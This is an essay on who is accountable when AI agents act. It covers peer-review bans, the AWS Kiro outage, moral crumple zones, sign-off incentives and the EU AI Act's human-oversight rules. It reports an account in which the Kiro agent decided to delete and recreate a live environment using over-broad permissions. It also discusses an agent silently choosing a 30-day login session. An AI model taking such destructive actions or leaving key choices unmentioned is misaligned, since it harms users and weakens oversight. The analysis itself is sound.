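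The penalty has a reasonable basis because the reviewers had agreed to the ban. A conference can also enforce a ban on language models more consistently than a ban on delegating judgment, which would require it to find out what each reviewer had been thinking. But the penalty also affected co-authors who may not have known about the review, and it did not depend on the quality of the rejected papers.

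Ye's main objection is that the penalty didn't depend on who had made the judgments in the review. One reviewer might use a model to find a flaw in a proof, check it independently and be able to defend it. Another might paste in a list of objections without understanding them. Both would break the strict rules, although only the second failed to do the job. Similarly, if coding agents were banned, we would know that the developer in the login session example had broken a rule, but not whether 30 days was a bad choice or whether the developer had considered it.

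### An outage at Amazon Web Services

If an agent with a person's permissions causes damage, the company may blame the person while others blame the agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an interruption two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon replied the same day in a post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*.

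The two accounts agree on several points. The interruption happened in December 2025 and affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one AWS region. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, with broader permissions than intended. Amazon added safeguards afterward, including mandatory review by a colleague before engineers get access to live systems.

They disagree about what mattered most:

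| Question | The Financial Times' account, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on | A misconfigured role, meaning that the access settings were wrong |
| Was AI at fault? | A senior AWS employee called such outages "entirely foreseeable" when engineers let an agent act without intervention | It was "user error, not AI error", and any developer tool or manual action could have caused it |
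| How serious was it? | The interruption lasted 13 hours | It was brief and extremely limited, and no customers asked about it |
| Was it the only one? | An Amazon AI tool was involved in another recent disruption | The claim that a second event affected AWS is false |

Both explanations of the cause can be true. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, the outage required both the broad permissions and Kiro's decision. Amazon emphasizes the permissions, while its critics emphasize the decision. A Shapley division would assign half the responsibility to each, but only because it treats them as equally necessary.

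Amazon is probably right that any tool could have caused the outage, but its claim leaves out how likely each tool was to cause it. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. If engineers almost never do that when fixing a small problem and Kiro does it one time in a hundred, then using the agent made the outage much more likely. Amazon has not published the figures needed for this comparison.

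It is also unclear who the user in "user error" was. The engineer who started Kiro may not have set up the role, and may not have known how much it allowed. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, but the public accounts do not show what the engineer saw or approved before the deletion. Each side also had reasons to favor its version. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and employees who dislike the company's push to use AI may be more willing to blame the AI.

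Amazon's fix makes sense under either account. A colleague reviewing the access might notice that the permissions are too broad, and one reviewing the planned change might object to deleting the environment. A company can therefore sometimes prevent a repeat without settling who was to blame.

### The nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had only limited control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

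One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then made the accident worse by reducing the emergency cooling. This was a real mistake, but they made it partly because the control panel was misleading.

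Some approvals of AI agents' actions are very similar. A permission prompt such as `python3 setup.py` gives the user almost no information, yet the record will show that they approved it. The dairy operator whom colleagues blamed for obeying a false alert is another case.

The 30-day session fits the idea less well. The developer could have quickly changed the number, asked the agent about security settings or read the code before keeping it. Nothing misled the developer about how long sessions lasted. But the agent didn't mention the number, and few developers read a large change closely enough to question one value. The idea fits best if the 30 days came from Auth.js's default settings and so appeared nowhere in the project's code.

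Blame can also shift from the person to the AI. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied conversations in which people could use AI-generated replies. When a conversation went badly, participants blamed their human partner less if AI had been involved. A developer might similarly escape criticism by saying that the agent chose 30 days, even if they had seen the number and ignored it. Elish's argument is therefore a reason to examine how much control a person had, not to excuse whoever was using the machine.

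### When a signature gives someone a reason to check

Defenders of sign-off can reply that it changes behavior before anything goes wrong. When one person is responsible for a patch, that person has more reason to check it carefully or refuse to sign.

A simple calculation shows when this should work. Let q be the probability that a change contains a serious mistake, r the probability that a careful review would catch it, L the loss the signer would suffer if it got through, and k the cost of the review. A signer who cares only about these costs will review the change if

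q × r × L > k.

Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious mistake, an uncaught mistake costs the signer $20,000, and a careful review takes $60 worth of time. If the review would catch half of the mistakes, it saves the signer an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100, so it is worth doing. If it would catch only one mistake in 20, it saves an average of $10, and a rational signer skips it. The signer still pays for mistakes, but the threat of paying no longer makes the work safer.

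This calculation shows how both sides can be right. Sign-off works well when the signer has a good chance of finding the problem, but a signer with little chance of finding it becomes a crumple zone. To make checking worthwhile in the second case, the company would have to raise the penalty from $20,000 to more than $120,000. Making the mistake easier to find would be cheaper and fairer. For example, the agent could state "sessions last 30 days" at the top of its summary. But the agent's maker has little reason to make this change if the customer's developer always takes the blame.

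The best experimental support for the reply is indirect. When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, the share of wrong chatbot answers they rejected roughly doubled. Sign-off also gives people something to lose, but it seldom comes with immediate feedback, and a developer who hears of no problems may conclude that careful checking is unnecessary.

### Owning particular judgments

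Ye proposes a compromise between dividing all the work and making one person answer for everything. An institution would identify the judgments that matter most and require a person to own each one. To own a judgment, the person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. For a peer review, these judgments might include how original the paper is, what its weaknesses are and whether to accept it. For a news article, they might include how to frame the facts and interpret the sources.

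A person can take responsibility for a judgment they didn't come up with, as long as they have assessed it themselves. For example, a reviewer can own an objection that a model suggested. Nobody then has to establish whose idea it was, which is the hardest problem in attribution, or keep a record of every prompt and revision.

Imteyaz and colleagues make a related case against relying on records. For a workshop in October 2026, they planned an exercise in which groups receive a report, its drafts and a log of every interaction with an AI agent. The groups must work out who had the main idea, whose view won a disagreement, and who should answer for the central claim if it is wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues predict that the groups will not be able to settle any of these questions from the log. They planned to create the materials themselves, so the exercise illustrates their argument rather than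 testing it. But they are right that the last question is partly about people's duties, which a log of who did what cannot determine.

A company could include the length of a login session on a short list of security decisions that someone must take responsibility for before a website goes live. A colleague would ask the developer, "Why 30 days and not 24 hours?" A developer who had never noticed the number would learn about it before a thief could use it. This would also work if the number came from a library's default settings, because the question is about how the website behaves, not who wrote the code.

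However, the proposal requires somebody to know in advance which judgments belong on the list, and the choices that cause trouble are often ones nobody thought about. If the company responds by listing 200 settings, developers will probably start approving them by default, as they do with permission prompts. A developer could also ask the agent for a justification and repeat it. Follow-up questions would make this harder, but they take a colleague's time. Ye supports the proposal with two illustrative cases, peer review and journalism, but does not test it.

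A developer who expects a reprimand for saying "the agent picked it" has a reason to invent an explanation. The company would then have someone to hold responsible for the decision but still not know how it was made.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts some of the responsibility on the companies that build AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the system, the people in charge must be able to:

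- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. This partly answers Elish's concern, since an untrained employee with no power to object would not qualify.

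The requirement about automation bias offers limited protection because it concerns awareness, which may not prevent the bias. Warnings did not protect essay writers from a biased assistant, and AI errors still misled physicians who had been trained in AI. A provider could do more by testing the system with planted errors and changing the design if overseers missed too many, but Article 14 does not specify what share of errors they must catch.

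For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. The checks must be separate because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These are systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The rules were originally due to apply to the first group from 2 August 2026 and to the second a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

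An ordinary coding agent that adds login to a website is not in either group, so Article 14 would not require its maker to point out the 30-day session length. If the developer were instead building a system that ranks job applicants, that system would be high-risk, and Article 14 would require its provider to let recruiters understand and override the rankings. Article 14 still would not cover the coding agent's choice of session length. Article 15 might, because it requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The provider would then have to justify the 30 days whether a person or an agent had chosen them.
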